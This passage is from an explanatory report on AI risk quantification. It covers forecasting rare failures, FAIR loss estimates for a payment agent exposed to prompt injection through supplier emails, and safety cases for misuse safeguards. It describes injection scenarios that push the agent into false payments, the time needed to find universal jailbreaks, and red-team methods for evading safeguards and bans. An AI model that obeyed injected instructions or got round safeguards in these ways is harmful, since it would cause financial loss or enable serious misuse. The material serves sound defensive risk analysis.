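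The method assumes that a query has some probability of causing a failure, even if it caused none in testing. Two queries that caused no failures might have failure probabilities of one in 100 and one in a billion. If the tester can measure these probabilities, the highest ones show how quickly the risk of failure grows as more queries arrive.

Suppose the firm wants to know how often the payment agent will pay the wrong amount on genuine invoices, with no attacker involved. It has 1,000 past supplier emails and expects 100,000 in the coming years. The forecast would take four steps:

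1. **Measure each email's failure probability.** The firm runs each email many times and counts the wrong payments. (If the failure is an exact piece of text, a tester can instead calculate its probability from the probabilities that the model gives each token.)
2. **Rank the emails.** Suppose the worst of the 1,000 has a failure probability of 1% and the tenth worst has 0.01%. About one email in 1,000 is then as bad as the first, and about one in 100 is as bad as the second.
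3. **Fit a line to the worst ones.** Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to −log(−log p). Extreme value theory suggests that for the highest values, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall roughly along a straight line.
4. **Extend the line.** The analyst reads off the probability that only one query in 100,000 should exceed.

The third step is easier to follow with powers of ten. The tenth-worst email has a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ and the worst has 10⁻², so the exponent halved when the number of emails rose from 100 to 1,000. A straight line means that it will halve again with each further tenfold increase:

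| Number of emails | Typical failure probability of the worst one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁴, or 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻², or 1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹, or 10% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻⁰·⁵, or about 32% | Forecast |

If the firm had sent each of the 1,000 test emails once, it would have seen no wrong payment about 98% of the time, but the forecast from the same line is about six wrong payments in 100,000 emails.

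Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict several kinds of bad behaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry, for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. But the forecasts depend on a few extreme measurements. If the worst email in the example had a failure probability of 0.5% instead of 1%, the forecast for 100,000 emails would fall from 32% to about 17%. The firm would also need to run an email tens of thousands of times to estimate a probability near 0.01%.

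The more serious limitation is the assumption that later queries will come from the same distribution as the test queries. That assumption is reasonable for genuine invoices, as long as the firm's suppliers and their paperwork stay much the same. It fails for adaptive attackers, who search for the inputs most likely to cause a failure and adjust their search as they learn.

The two versions of Shade show how large the error could be. The older attacker made 8,000 attempts on Opus 5 across the 40 scenarios, and 2.68% succeeded. More attempts by the same attacker would turn up worse individual cases, but the average success rate would stay close to 2.68%. The stronger attacker, a different source of attacks, had a success rate of 90.93%, which no extrapolation from the older attacker's results would have predicted.

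The competition gives some evidence on the other side. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against each model accumulated roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, even though hundreds of people were learning and adapting throughout, so the early success rate was a fair guide to the later one. For several models, however, successes rose more steeply somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had discovered an effective attack and begun to reuse it. A forecast made just before that rise would have been too low.

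The firm could therefore use an extreme value forecast for the agent's ordinary mistakes, and perhaps for crude attacks that criminals send unchanged to thousands of companies. For an attacker who studies this agent, the firm would do better to start from the 95% success rate in scenario A and ask how likely the attacker is to find a similar email.

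## Estimating yearly loss with FAIR

A campaign against the payment agent succeeds 4.2% of the time if attackers pick scenarios at random, and 95% of the time if they all know that scenario A works. The firm set its limits in dollars per year, so it also needs to estimate the number of campaigns per year and the cost of each success. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a method for combining these figures into an estimate of yearly loss.

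Jack Jones, a former chief information security officer, created FAIR. The Open Group, a technology standards consortium, first published a version in January 2009. The two parts of its current edition are *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1*, which defines the terms, and *Risk Analysis (O-RA), Version 2.0.1*, which covers the calculations. The FAIR Institute, a separate body, maintains a very similar model in *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025). Banks were early users, and *Modelling cyber risk*, a Risk.net article from before the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, described FAIR as their most common approach to quantifying cyber threats.

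### The FAIR tree

FAIR defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss", and splits each half into smaller factors. On the frequency side, a threat event is an act that could cause a loss, such as an attack, and a loss event is one that does. Susceptibility is the probability that a threat event becomes a loss event. (The Open Group's main term for this is "vulnerability", which many security staff use for a software flaw. The FAIR Institute settled on "susceptibility" in its 2025 edition, as Tucker, in *FAIR Standards Update*, explains.)

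loss event frequency = threat event frequency × susceptibility

Primary loss comes directly from the event, while secondary loss comes from how other people react to it, for example when customers leave or a regulator imposes a fine. Secondary loss doesn't follow every event, so it has its own probability.

| Factor | Unit | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat event frequency | Events per year | 10 campaigns |
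| Susceptibility | Probability | The chance that a campaign obtains a false payment |
| Loss event frequency | Events per year | Successful campaigns |
| Primary loss | Dollars per event | Money the bank cannot recover, and staff time |
| Secondary loss | Probability, and dollars when it happens | Claims or lost business if outsiders react |

At the next level of the tree, threat event frequency depends on how often attackers come into contact with the system and how likely they are to act when they do. That likelihood depends on the value, effort and danger they expect. Susceptibility depends on whether the attacker's capability exceeds the strength of the defences. Analysts express both as percentiles of the attacker population.

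The Open Group advises analysts to work at the highest level for which they have good data. A red team's results are direct evidence about susceptibility, so the firm can skip the percentiles. The percentiles would also be awkward to use here, because the same email from the same criminal can fail one day and succeed the next.

### Matching the rate to the event

The success rate belongs in the susceptibility box, but its unit has to match the threat event. A firm that counts messages needs the per-attempt rate, while one that counts campaigns needs the chance that a whole campaign succeeds. Multiplying 10 campaigns by the per-attempt rate of 0.5% would give 0.05 successes and a loss of $2,000 a year, far too low under any of the assumptions below.

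| Threat event | Events per year | Susceptibility | Successes per year | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A message | 200 | 0.5% | 1 | $40,000 |
| A campaign using a random scenario | 10 | 4.2% | 0.42 | About $17,000 |
| A campaign using scenario A | 10 | 95% | 9.5 | About $380,000 |

The first two rows describe the same attackers, but one gives more than twice the loss of the other because the message count includes false payments made after an attacker's first. The campaign rows assume that someone notices the first false payment and shuts the attacker out, so each successful campaign costs one payment of $40,000. If nobody noticed, ten informed campaigns would lead to about 28 false payments and cost about $1.1 million.

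Counting messages can also understate the chance of a bad year. The firm's limits are an expected loss below $50,000 and at most a 10% chance of losing more than $100,000. If successes averaged one a year and didn't cluster, the chance of three or more would be about 8%, and the agent would seem to meet both limits. But successes do cluster, which raises that chance to about 17% if attackers choose scenarios at random and nobody stops them. The agent then fails the second limit, although its expected loss is still $40,000.

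### Adding human approval

If attackers know about scenario A, the agent misses both limits by a wide margin, so the firm considers having an employee approve every payment. If the employee catches 90% of the false ones, susceptibility falls from 95% to 9.5%, and the firm can expect 0.95 successful campaigns and a loss of about $38,000 a year. Losing more than $100,000 would take at least three successes, which has a probability of about 7%, so the agent would meet both limits.

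| Share of false payments caught | Successes per year | Expected loss | Chance of three or more | Meets both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | $380,000 | Over 99% | No |
| 80% | 1.9 | $76,000 | 30% | No |
| 90% | 0.95 | $38,000 | 7% | Yes |
| 95% | 0.475 | $19,000 | 1% | Yes |

If the employee catches 87%, the expected loss would already be just under $50,000. The limit on bad years is stricter and requires the employee to catch a little over 88%.

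These figures rest on several simplifications. For example, the probabilities come from the Poisson distribution, which assumes that campaigns happen independently at a steady average rate. But campaigns may not be independent, because criminals who find a working email may share it. Bad years would then be more common than the table suggests.

The calculation also fixes every loss at $40,000. For the stolen money alone, this overstates, if anything, the chance of losing more than $100,000. No payment can exceed $50,000, so two can never total more than $100,000, and three smaller ones might not either. But a fixed loss leaves out rare secondary losses. If one success in 20 led to a further $200,000 in legal claims, the expected loss with 90% approval would rise only to $47,500, but the chance of losing more than $100,000 would rise to about 11%, which is over the limit.

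The assumption about approval is the most doubtful, because it treats the employee as equally likely to catch any false payment. The same people will probably miss the same convincing invoices, and an attacker who learns which ones get through will send more of them. The table also assumes that a caught payment ends the campaign. If the employee rejects the payment without blocking the sender and the attacker keeps writing, each message has a 1.4% chance of getting past both the agent and the employee, and a campaign of 20 succeeds about 25% of the time. The expected loss is then about $98,000 a year, even though the employee still catches 90% of false payments.

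The Open Group calls a risk like this "fragile", meaning that attacks are frequent and losses stay low only because of a single preventive control. The firm's managers should see that word next to the $38,000, because the estimate would rise tenfold if the employee stopped checking.

The firm can test its employees as well as its agent. If they caught 45 of 50 false payments in an exercise, the 95% interval for their catch rate would run from about 78% to 97%. The expected loss would be about $84,000 at the low end of that interval and $11,000 at the high end. The uncertainty about scenario A matters much less. Its per-attempt rate could be from 6% to 27%, but even at 6%, a campaign of 20 messages would succeed 71% of the time. With a 90% catch rate, the expected loss would stay between about $28,000 and $40,000. The firm should therefore probably spend any further testing money on the approval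 step.

### Using ranges instead of single values

FAIR analysts normally enter ranges. The Open Group asks them to choose a minimum and a maximum so that they are 90% confident the true value lies between them. An analyst can check that confidence with an imaginary bet, which The Open Group takes from the writer Douglas Hubbard. The analyst chooses between winning $1,000 if the true value falls inside the range and spinning a wheel that pays $1,000 nine times out of ten. An analyst who prefers the wheel is less than 90% confident and should widen the range, while one with no preference has set the range about right.

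The analyst also chooses a distribution, which describes how likely each value in the range is. The Open Group suggests a log-normal distribution for losses that are usually small but occasionally enormous. That would suit the payment agent's legal claims better than its payments, which are capped at $50,000.

A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the ranges by playing out thousands of imaginary years. One year for the payment agent might go like this:

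1. The program draws the number of campaigns. This year there are 12.
2. It draws whether each campaign gets the agent to order a false payment. Eleven do.
3. It draws a catch rate for the employees from the firm's range, and then whether they stop each payment. They stop nine.
4. It draws the size of the two remaining losses, $31,000 and $47,000, and records a total of $78,000.

After 10,000 such years, the average total estimates the expected yearly loss, and the share of years with losses above $100,000 estimates the chance of a very bad year.

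Ranges can change the decision even when the averages stay the same. Suppose the firm thinks its employees' true catch rate is equally likely to be 80%, 90% or 100%. The average is still 90% and the expected loss is still $38,000. But if the rate is 80%, the chance of three or more successes is 30%, which raises the overall chance from 7% to 12%, so the agent fails.

This result depends on drawing the catch rate once per simulated year. If the program drew a new rate for every payment, high and low rates would cancel out within the year and the result would return to 7%. One draw per year is more realistic because the same employees work all year. FAIR tools may not do this by default, since The Open Group assumes that the risk factors are independent and identically distributed.

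A loss exceedance curve shows the results of a simulation. The horizontal axis is an amount of money, and the height of the curve is the chance that the year's loss will be greater than that amount. These are four points on the payment agent's curve, first with a catch rate of exactly 90% and then with the uncertain one:

| Loss in the year | Chance of losing more, catch rate 90% | Chance of losing more, catch rate uncertain |
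|---|---|---|
| $0 | 61% | 49% |
| $50,000 | 25% | 27% |
| $100,000 | 7% | 12% |
| $150,000 | 1.6% | 5% |

The firm's second limit is the point on this graph at $100,000 and 10%, and the curve has to pass below it. The uncertain version has more years with no loss, but also more very bad years. A manager who saw only the average would miss both differences.

### FAIR-AIR and prompt injection

The FAIR Institute has adapted the method to AI under the name FAIR-AIR. Jacqueline Lebo of the security company Safe Security wrote the institute's *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook*, which has five steps. An organisation works out how it is exposed to generative AI, describes loss scenarios, quantifies them with FAIR, decides which to treat and compares the options. The exposures include employees using unapproved chatbots, models run by outside suppliers, and active attacks.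 The playbook's sample result is a 5% probability that employees will leak sensitive information through a model in the next year, at a cost of $5 million. Tucker describes FAIR-AIR as a set of best practices, not a formal FAIR standard.

Prompt injection appears in this material as a new kind of scenario. Lebo's *What's New about Generative AI Risk?* describes only injections that a user types in, not those hidden in an email. The FAIR Institute's *Navigating the New Frontier* is closer to the payment agent's problem because it warns that attackers can manipulate a supplier's AI agent into leaking data or executing unauthorised commands.

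The FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents* gives the most detailed treatment. It borrows Meta's "Rule of Two", under which an agent should be able to do no more than two of these in one session: read untrusted content, reach sensitive systems or data, and change things or communicate externally. The payment agent can do all three. The FAIR Institute puts susceptibility to targeted prompt injection close to 100% for such an agent when there is no human approval or other check. This is consistent with the 95% for informed campaigns.

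The FAIR Institute's worked example is an agent that scans 500 suppliers a day and emails them about security problems. The institute assumes that one scan in 200 produces a harmful email, through prompt injection or the model's own error, and converts this to 2.5 emails a week. But at 500 scans a day, that rate produces 2.5 harmful emails a day. At the stated primary loss of $50,000 to $250,000 per incident, that would be $46 million to $228 million a year, not the $6 million to $12 million in the example.

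The example also counts every scan as a threat event. This makes sense for the agent's own errors, which could happen on any scan. For prompt injection, only scans that include hostile content should count, and the number of those scans depends on the attackers.

The recommended treatment is to have a person send each email and keep the sending step away from untrusted content. The FAIR Institute expects human review to bring susceptibility to "near zero" for the worst emails, and the yearly loss to fall from $12 million to under $50,000, a reduction of more than 99.5%. The example contains no test of how often reviewers catch a bad email, and for the payment agent the difference between 80% and 90% was enough to reverse the decision.

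### Scarce data and expert guesses

Critics of FAIR often start with the lack of loss data, and prompt injection illustrates the problem. In August 2026, the software security non-profit OWASP published a new list of the top ten risks for language model applications. Practitioners put prompt injection first, but it would not have made the list on recorded incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to stop these attacks, so fewer successful ones reach public databases. Criminals may also have easier ways to steal money. A firm should expect a very different number of campaigns depending on which explanation it accepts.

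The Open Group concedes that no method can substantiate estimates of rare events as well as frequent ones, but replies that an absence of events is a kind of data. If the payment agent had run for a year without human approval and the firm had found no false payments, the firm could rule out ten informed campaigns having arrived that year, because the chance of finding none would then have been less than one in 10,000. It would learn much less about the random attackers, since about two years in three would pass without a false payment from them. A year without false payments also wouldn't show whether someone will discover scenario A the next year.

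Another complaint is that FAIR makes guesses look like measurements. In *Modelling cyber risk*, Rohan Amin, then chief information security officer at JP Morgan, calls a model of the loss from a particular cyber event "at best, a guess". Critics in the same article object that the results are only as reliable as the inputs. They are right, and the playbook's sample result, a 5% chance of a $5 million loss, is open to this criticism because it gives no range around either number. The Open Group itself warns analysts not to report more precision than their data can support, and requires them to record where each estimate came from.

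But a firm that refuses to estimate still has to decide whether to run the agent, and its managers will make the same guesses without writing them down. Written guesses are easier to correct. Readers can find the mistake in the FAIR Institute's example by redoing the arithmetic, which they couldn't do with a rating of "High". The calculation can also show which guess matters. The firm only needs to know whether its employees' catch rate is above 88%. That is still hard to establish, since even 450 catches out of 500 would leave the lower end of the 95% interval at about 87%.

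### Attackers who respond to defences

In FAIR, the analyst lowers the probability of action if a defence makes an attack look harder, less profitable or more dangerous, because fewer people will try it. The Open Group gives the example of robbers who notice new cameras around a cash machine. FAIR has no equivalent mechanism for an attacker who studies the defence and finds a way around it. One bank risk manager quoted in *Modelling cyber risk* doubts that losses fall in proportion to controls, because controls are "only as good as the weakest link".

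An analyst can deal with part of this by treating different attackers as different scenarios. The Open Group recommends separate analyses when attackers differ greatly in capability, and when analysts disagree about an input. For the payment agent, the analyst can use this approach to estimate how many informed attackers the firm could tolerate without human approval. If one attacker in ten used scenario A and the rest picked at random from the other scenarios, about 11% of campaigns would succeed. The expected loss would be about $45,000, and the chance of three or more successes would be almost exactly 10%. The agent would therefore reach the firm's limit with one informed campaign a year.

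A simulation cannot predict whether that attacker will appear. Because people can keep probing the agent, the yearly figure reflects only what was known when it was calculated, and the firm should recalculate it when a red team, a supplier or a criminal finds something new.

### One failure at many firms

Thousands of companies may build their agents on the same model, so one newly discovered attack could work against many of them in the same week. Repeating one attack can be very damaging even within a single company. The FAIR Institute's *Managing the Lethal Trifecta of Third-Party & Agentic AI Risk* describes how attackers took over roughly 20,000 Instagram accounts through a Meta support bot that could change an account's email address without human verification.

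Whether other firms suffer losses at the same time doesn't affect one firm's expected loss, but it matters greatly to an insurer. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. The insurer's expected loss is $10 million a year whether or not the firms' losses are independent. If they are independent, it can expect about ten losses a year and will very rarely see more than 20. If they all come from one shared model, it will have no losses in most years but will owe $1 billion once a century on average.

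Insurers' behaviour suggests that they take correlated AI losses seriously. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and finds no public product that covers the accumulated losses when one model provider's failure hits many policyholders. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, cited in the paper, thinks insurers could absorb a very large AI loss at one company but cannot readily price "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

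Insurers are divided over whether to cover losses at individual firms. Leung and colleagues found a public position for 461 combinations of threat and product. Insurers claimed to cover the threat in about 53% of these, excluded it in 20% and left it unclear in the rest. The figures come largely from marketing material and public filings, and the researchers treat the 53% as an upper bound because actual policy wording may be narrower. Some insurers now sell policies for the failures of AI agents, while others are withdrawing cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has filed a much broader exclusion.

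Leung and colleagues point out that some insurers cover threats that others exclude, so many exclusions are commercial choices and don't prove that a risk is impossible to price. The lack of cover for accumulated losses is stronger evidence, because insurance depends on losses being independent and these are not. A firm that uses the same model as thousands of others should be cautious about assuming that its insurer, its bank's fraud team and its model supplier will all be able to help at once.

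The payment agent's firm may already have a computer crime policy, but it may not mention AI. A criminal's email could persuade the agent to pay without anyone breaking into a computer system, and Leung and colleagues note that insurers could dispute whether such prompt injection counts as "unauthorized access." Until the insurer confirms in writing that it would cover this loss, the firm should not reduce its estimate of $40,000 per successful attack.

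## Arguing from attacker effort: safety cases for misuse safeguards

The payment agent's firm can estimate a yearly loss because it knows roughly what a false payment costs and could survive several of them. But a developer whose model might help someone make a biological weapon has no record of such losses and can't wait for one to build up. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar shortage of data for most harms from AI and uses structured estimates from experts instead.

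Developers have also borrowed the safety case, a type of structured argument, from industries where accidents are rare and severe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the UK nuclear industry in 1965. The writer of a safety case starts with a broad claim, such as "this reactor is safe to operate here", and splits it into smaller claims until there is evidence for each one.

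This approach suits catastrophic misuse because much of the evidence can come from earlier links in the chain. A developer can test what its model can do and how long its safeguards delay an attacker, and neither test requires a past catastrophe. Other links, such as how many people will try, still depend on judgement, but the safety case makes clear which ones do.

A safety case is harder to write when the model is capable of helping an attacker and only its safeguards prevent it. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that it was still largely unclear what a safety case for an advanced AI system would look like. Two publications from 2025 made this much more concrete for misuse safeguards.

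### The UK's five steps

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* appeared in February 2025. It recommends that developers take five steps:

1. **State the requirements.** The developer turns a rule for users, such as a ban on cyberattacks, into a requirement that the safeguards must prevent them. It also names the attackers it has in mind and its assumptions.
2. **Plan the safeguards.** Some stop a user from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, some keep dangerous people from using it at all, and some maintain the other safeguards over time.
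3. **Document the evidence.** This can include red teaming, tests on existing sets of requests and automated attacks. Outside parties should gather some of the evidence or review it.
4. **Plan regular reassessment.** New jailbreaks can weaken safeguards that were strong enough at launch.
5. **Decide whether all this is sufficient.** The developer writes a justification that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to meet them, and ideally lets outsiders criticise it.

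The fifth step is the difficult one, because the developer needs a measure to compare with a limit. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the AI Security Institute asks which measure of a safeguard's strength would let a developer set a threshold for a given level of risk. Its proposed answer comes from a paper its staff wrote with researchers from Redwood Research and elsewhere. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) measures the evasion cost, which is the time or money an attacker must spend to get past the safeguards, and then estimates how many attackers would give up before spending that much.

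### Paying a red team to find the evasion cost

The paper considers a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. It defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks.

The developer has trained the assistant to refuse harmful requests, and separate programs check each request and each answer. Users have to prove their identity. Those who keep making suspicious requests lose their accounts, and the developer may report them to the police. The developer also pays people who report jailbreaks, buys jailbreaks on black markets when a novice could afford them, and retrains its defences every 24 hours against the jailbreaks it finds.

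Experts on the harm write a set of harmful requests covering the stages an attacker would go through. The people who build the safeguards don't see this set, so that they can't tune the safeguards to it. The red team then tries to get the assistant to fulfil the requests. Its members can reword a request, split it into parts or start with the easiest one. They may use anything a novice could, including jailbreaks for sale. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the unguarded model's.

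The developer hires contractors for their skill at evading safeguards and pays them a wage plus a bonus for success, because a red team that makes little effort would make the safeguards look stronger than they are. It drops contractors who do much worse than the rest. None of them should own shares in the company, because a shareholder might prefer not to delay a launch. Members of the public can also take part, but they earn money only for requests they fulfil.

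Each red teamer's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent. One person might fulfil no requests for 30 hours, then discover a universal jailbreak and fulfil 40 in an afternoon. Another might need an hour for every request. Both would have fulfilled 40 requests after roughly the same time, but the first result is more dangerous because anyone who learns of the jailbreak can skip the 30 hours. The developer combines the curves and extends them to longer periods than it tested.

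Account bans need a separate test. If the developer banned its red teamers, they would spend much of their time opening new accounts and find fewer jailbreaks. So in the main test, the developer only tells them when they would have been banned and adds time to their total. To find out how much time to add, a second red team tries to get past the identity checks. If that takes two days on average, each ban adds two days. Experts then adjust the figure to account for illegal methods that a red team can't use.

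If a developer retrains its defences daily, a red teamer with a new universal jailbreak could rush through the whole set of requests before the next update, whereas a real attacker could use only a few answers a day. In the example, the developer therefore updates its defences after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported how long his team at the AI Security Institute took to develop universal jailbreaks. One model took about 10 minutes, with an attack that was already public. Another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. The team had broken every model it had tested. Davies called time "a pretty rough metric", and it covers only the search for a working technique, not the further effort needed when an attacker loses accounts or the technique stops working.

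### The uplift model

Evasion time doesn't measure how much harm the safeguards prevent. An extra month may not deter someone who would have spent two years on an attack anyway, while someone who was only curious may quit after a day. Clymer and colleagues therefore estimate uplift, the amount of harm the assistant adds. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) similarly define harmful uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow.

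The expected harm in a year is the number of attempts, multiplied by the average chance of success, multiplied by the damage from one success:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts a year and D is the expected damage per success. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to work before they give up, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who works for time t. The integral is the average chance of success, weighted by the share of attackers who work for each length of time.

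The developer needs three versions of p(t): p_none for a world without the assistant, p_pre for the assistant before safeguards, and p_post for the assistant with them. Uplift is then a subtraction:

uplift = R(with the safeguarded assistant) − R(without the assistant)

Experts estimate p_none, and tests of the model's dangerous capabilities help them estimate p_pre. The red team's results turn p_pre into p_post:

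p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Q is the number of harmful requests a novice completes per week with the unguarded model, so r requests take r/Q weeks. E(r) is the extra time needed to evade the safeguards for those r requests. The attacker can still reach the same chance of success, but it takes that much longer. If 12 weeks with the unguarded model give a 10% chance of success and evading the safeguards adds eight weeks, an attacker needs 20 weeks for the same 10%.

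The paper's equation for risk without the assistant needs to be corrected before use. It contains p_pre, the curve for the unguarded model, but under the paper's definitions, it should contain p_none.

### A worked case

Suppose that novices make 20 attempts a year at some large-scale harm. Half of them quit after four weeks, 40% after 12 weeks and 10% after 26 weeks. The safeguards cost each of them eight weeks. (These invented numbers are far higher than anyone should accept for a real catastrophe, but they keep the arithmetic readable.)

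| When the attacker quits | Attempts a year | Chance without AI | Chance with the unguarded model | Chance with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks | 10 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| After 12 weeks | 8 | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| After 26 weeks | 2 | 5% | 30% | 20% |
| **Expected successes a year** | | **0.18** | **1.6** | **0.56** |

The last column shows each attacker's chance of success on the unguarded curve after subtracting eight weeks from their time. Those who quit after four weeks never get past the safeguards. Those who quit after 12 weeks have four left, which gives them a 2% chance. The most patient have 18 weeks left, which gives them a 20% chance.

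Without safeguards, the uplift is 1.6 − 0.18, or 1.42 extra successes a year. With them, it is 0.56 − 0.18, or 0.38. If each success caused $1 billion of damage, the assistant would add $380 million of expected damage a year with safeguards and $1.42 billion without them. The misprinted equation would give 0.56 − 1.6, or −1.04, which would mean that releasing the assistant prevented about one success a year.

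The safeguards work much better against impatient attackers. They cut the uplift contributed by the 18 attackers who quit by week 12 from 0.92 to 0.08, but cut the uplift contributed by the two most patient only from 0.5 to 0.3. Those two now account for nearly four-fifths of the remaining uplift. Reducing the risk further would require something that stops people who are prepared to work for six months, and another week of delay wouldn't do much.

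Eight weeks is also a demanding target for a safeguard. At 40 hours a week, it is 320 hours, about 46 times the seven hours Davies's team needed. Novices would presumably be slower than his team, but they could also buy or copy someone else's technique. If one day's search were enough to unlock the assistant permanently, the uplift would stay close to 1.42. To reach eight weeks, the safeguards would probably have to make attackers spend effort repeatedly, through bans and rapid updates.

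At the other extreme, the formula can overstate the benefit of safeguards. If evasion took 30 weeks, the formula would put every attacker's chance at zero, which is lower than the chance without AI. But an attacker could ignore the assistant and use conventional tools, so the analyst should never let p_post fall below p_none.

Now suppose someone publishes a universal jailbreak, so that evading the safeguards takes almost no effort. The uplift returns to 1.42 for as long as the jailbreak works.

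### Continuous testing and the one-month correction period

Because of this possibility, Clymer and colleagues have their developer test the safeguards both before and after release. The developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below a threshold, T. After release, red teamers keep testing. They may search for months, and they watch the internet and black markets for new techniques. If the developer predicts from these tests that the risk will exceed T, it corrects the problem within one month by repairing the safeguards or, if that fails, by restricting access.

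Clymer and colleagues say that the one-month limit is an arbitrary choice. To check whether it would be quick enough, they simulated a deployment many times. Novices start their attempts at random dates, and at some point a universal jailbreak makes all the safeguards useless. The risk then rises gradually, because a novice with an unguarded model still has weeks or months of work to do. In the simulation, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a developer with a one-month limit would have plenty of time.

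The three months came from example settings, so they are not evidence about any real model. The delay also depends on when the developer finds out, because the month in the safety case starts when the developer identifies the problem. People who find a jailbreak may keep it to themselves, and if they used it for ten weeks before anyone noticed, a further month would be too long. The developer's offer to buy jailbreaks should help, but only if the finders would rather have the money than keep the jailbreak secret.

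The number of failures matters too. In the worked case, suppose the developer's threshold is 0.5 extra successes a year, and assume, pessimistically, that the risk rises as soon as the safeguards fail. One month at the higher rate would raise the year's uplift from 0.38 to about 0.47, which is still under the threshold. Two such months would raise it to about 0.55. So if the safeguards failed twice in a year, a developer could meet its one-month deadline both times and still exceed its threshold.

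Restricting access is the last resort, and a developer can do it quickly, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 after the US export controls. It's less clear that a company would do the same without government intervention, just because its own risk estimate had exceeded a set threshold, if doing so would cost it money.

### The claim tree

Clymer and colleagues put all of this together as a tree of claims, in which each claim depends on the ones below it. In slightly simplified form:

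- The assistant does not raise the risk of this class of harm above T.
  - It could do so in only one way, by helping novices along a particular path to the harm.
  - If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its policies, the risk from that path stays below T.
    - The developer corrects problems within one month of identifying them.
    - The tests do not underestimate the risk one month ahead.
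      - The set of requests represents what attackers would ask for.
      - The safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in use.
      - The red teamers are more competent on average than novices, with comparable resources and good incentives.
      - The model behaves in the test as it would in use.
      - The developer has not overestimated the time that bans cost.
      - The uplift model does not underestimate the current risk.
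      - The simulation covers the worst case, in which the safeguards suddenly fail.
    - The forecast for the next month is below T.
  - The safeguards will stay in place for as long as the assistant is available.

The tree's branches end in 11 claims. The paper lists only expert assessment as evidence for four of them, which concern the single path to harm, the set of requests, the uplift model and the simulation. This is understandable in an example about an imaginary company, but a real developer would need to say who the experts were, what they had seen and how much they disagreed.

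### Requests that don't represent the threat

A red team can measure the effort needed to evade safeguards only for the requests it is given to test, and that effort can vary widely between subjects. Davies's team needed about five hours to break one model's safeguards for a narrow category of biological requests, but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests to the same model. He attributes the difference to the developer's extra work on the biological category. If an attacker can get useful help through requests that fall just outside the well-guarded category, a test confined to that category will greatly overstate the effort the attacker needs.

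Clymer and colleagues accept that some harms have too many routes to list. They suggest testing with requests that the model should be especially easy to persuade to fulfil, perhaps because they look almost innocent. If the red team can't get the model to fulfil those, it probably can't get it to fulfil the others. The developer would still have to show that the chosen requests are easier than the others.

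The problem is worse when the real requests are too dangerous to show to a large red team, because the developer may substitute safer ones. It then has to show that its safeguards treat both kinds of request alike, and an outside reader may find this hard to check without seeing the originals.

### Attackers who are better than the red team

*Safety Cases* (2024), an earlier paper by Clymer and others, concedes that red teams will inevitably miss some lines of attack. It instead proposes using a red team that is "sufficiently competitive" with real attackers. To argue that a red team meets this standard, the developer has to work out who the attackers might be, what resources they have and how motivated they are.

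Suppose real attackers in the worked example get past the safeguards in four weeks, instead of the eight the red team needed. If the chance of success rises linearly between the example's data points, expected successes increase to 0.98 a year and the uplift increases to 0.80, which is more than double the developer's estimate and well over its threshold. An error of this size is quite possible, since better training made Gray Swan's automated attacker far more successful against Claude Opus 5.

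Other features of the test, however, make the red team's task easier than a real attacker's. Red teamers can take requests in any order, and they learn the score of each answer they submit, whereas a novice might unknowingly waste weeks on a wrong answer. They also know at least as much about the safeguards as attackers do. Shah and colleagues add that the red team should be separate from the people who build the safeguards, because the two groups might otherwise share blind spots.

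But the claim tree compares the average red teamer with the average novice. A popular assistant has millions of users, and it takes only one unusually talented person to find a universal jailbreak and post it online, even if that person doesn't want to hurt anyone. Testing before launch can't settle whether this will happen, so the argument depends heavily on continuous testing and quick correction.

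The definition of a novice also leaves out well-funded groups with trained scientists, which have more than $30,000 and might get through the safeguards faster. The developer has to rule out significant help to these groups under the first branch of the tree, where the evidence is an expert's reading of the capability tests.

### Numbers that only experts can supply

Red teaming provides E(r), the effort needed to evade the safeguards. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage per success, the time attackers are willing to invest and the chance of success without AI. They also use capability tests to estimate the chance of success with the unguarded model. The result can be very sensitive to these estimates. If the number of attempts doubles, so does the uplift. In the worked case, if the share of attackers willing to work for 26 weeks were 20% instead of 10%, with 30% quitting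 at 12 weeks, the uplift would rise from 0.38 to 0.66. Nobody has surveyed such attackers about how long they would keep trying, so an expert could easily and reasonably estimate that share at either 10% or 20%.

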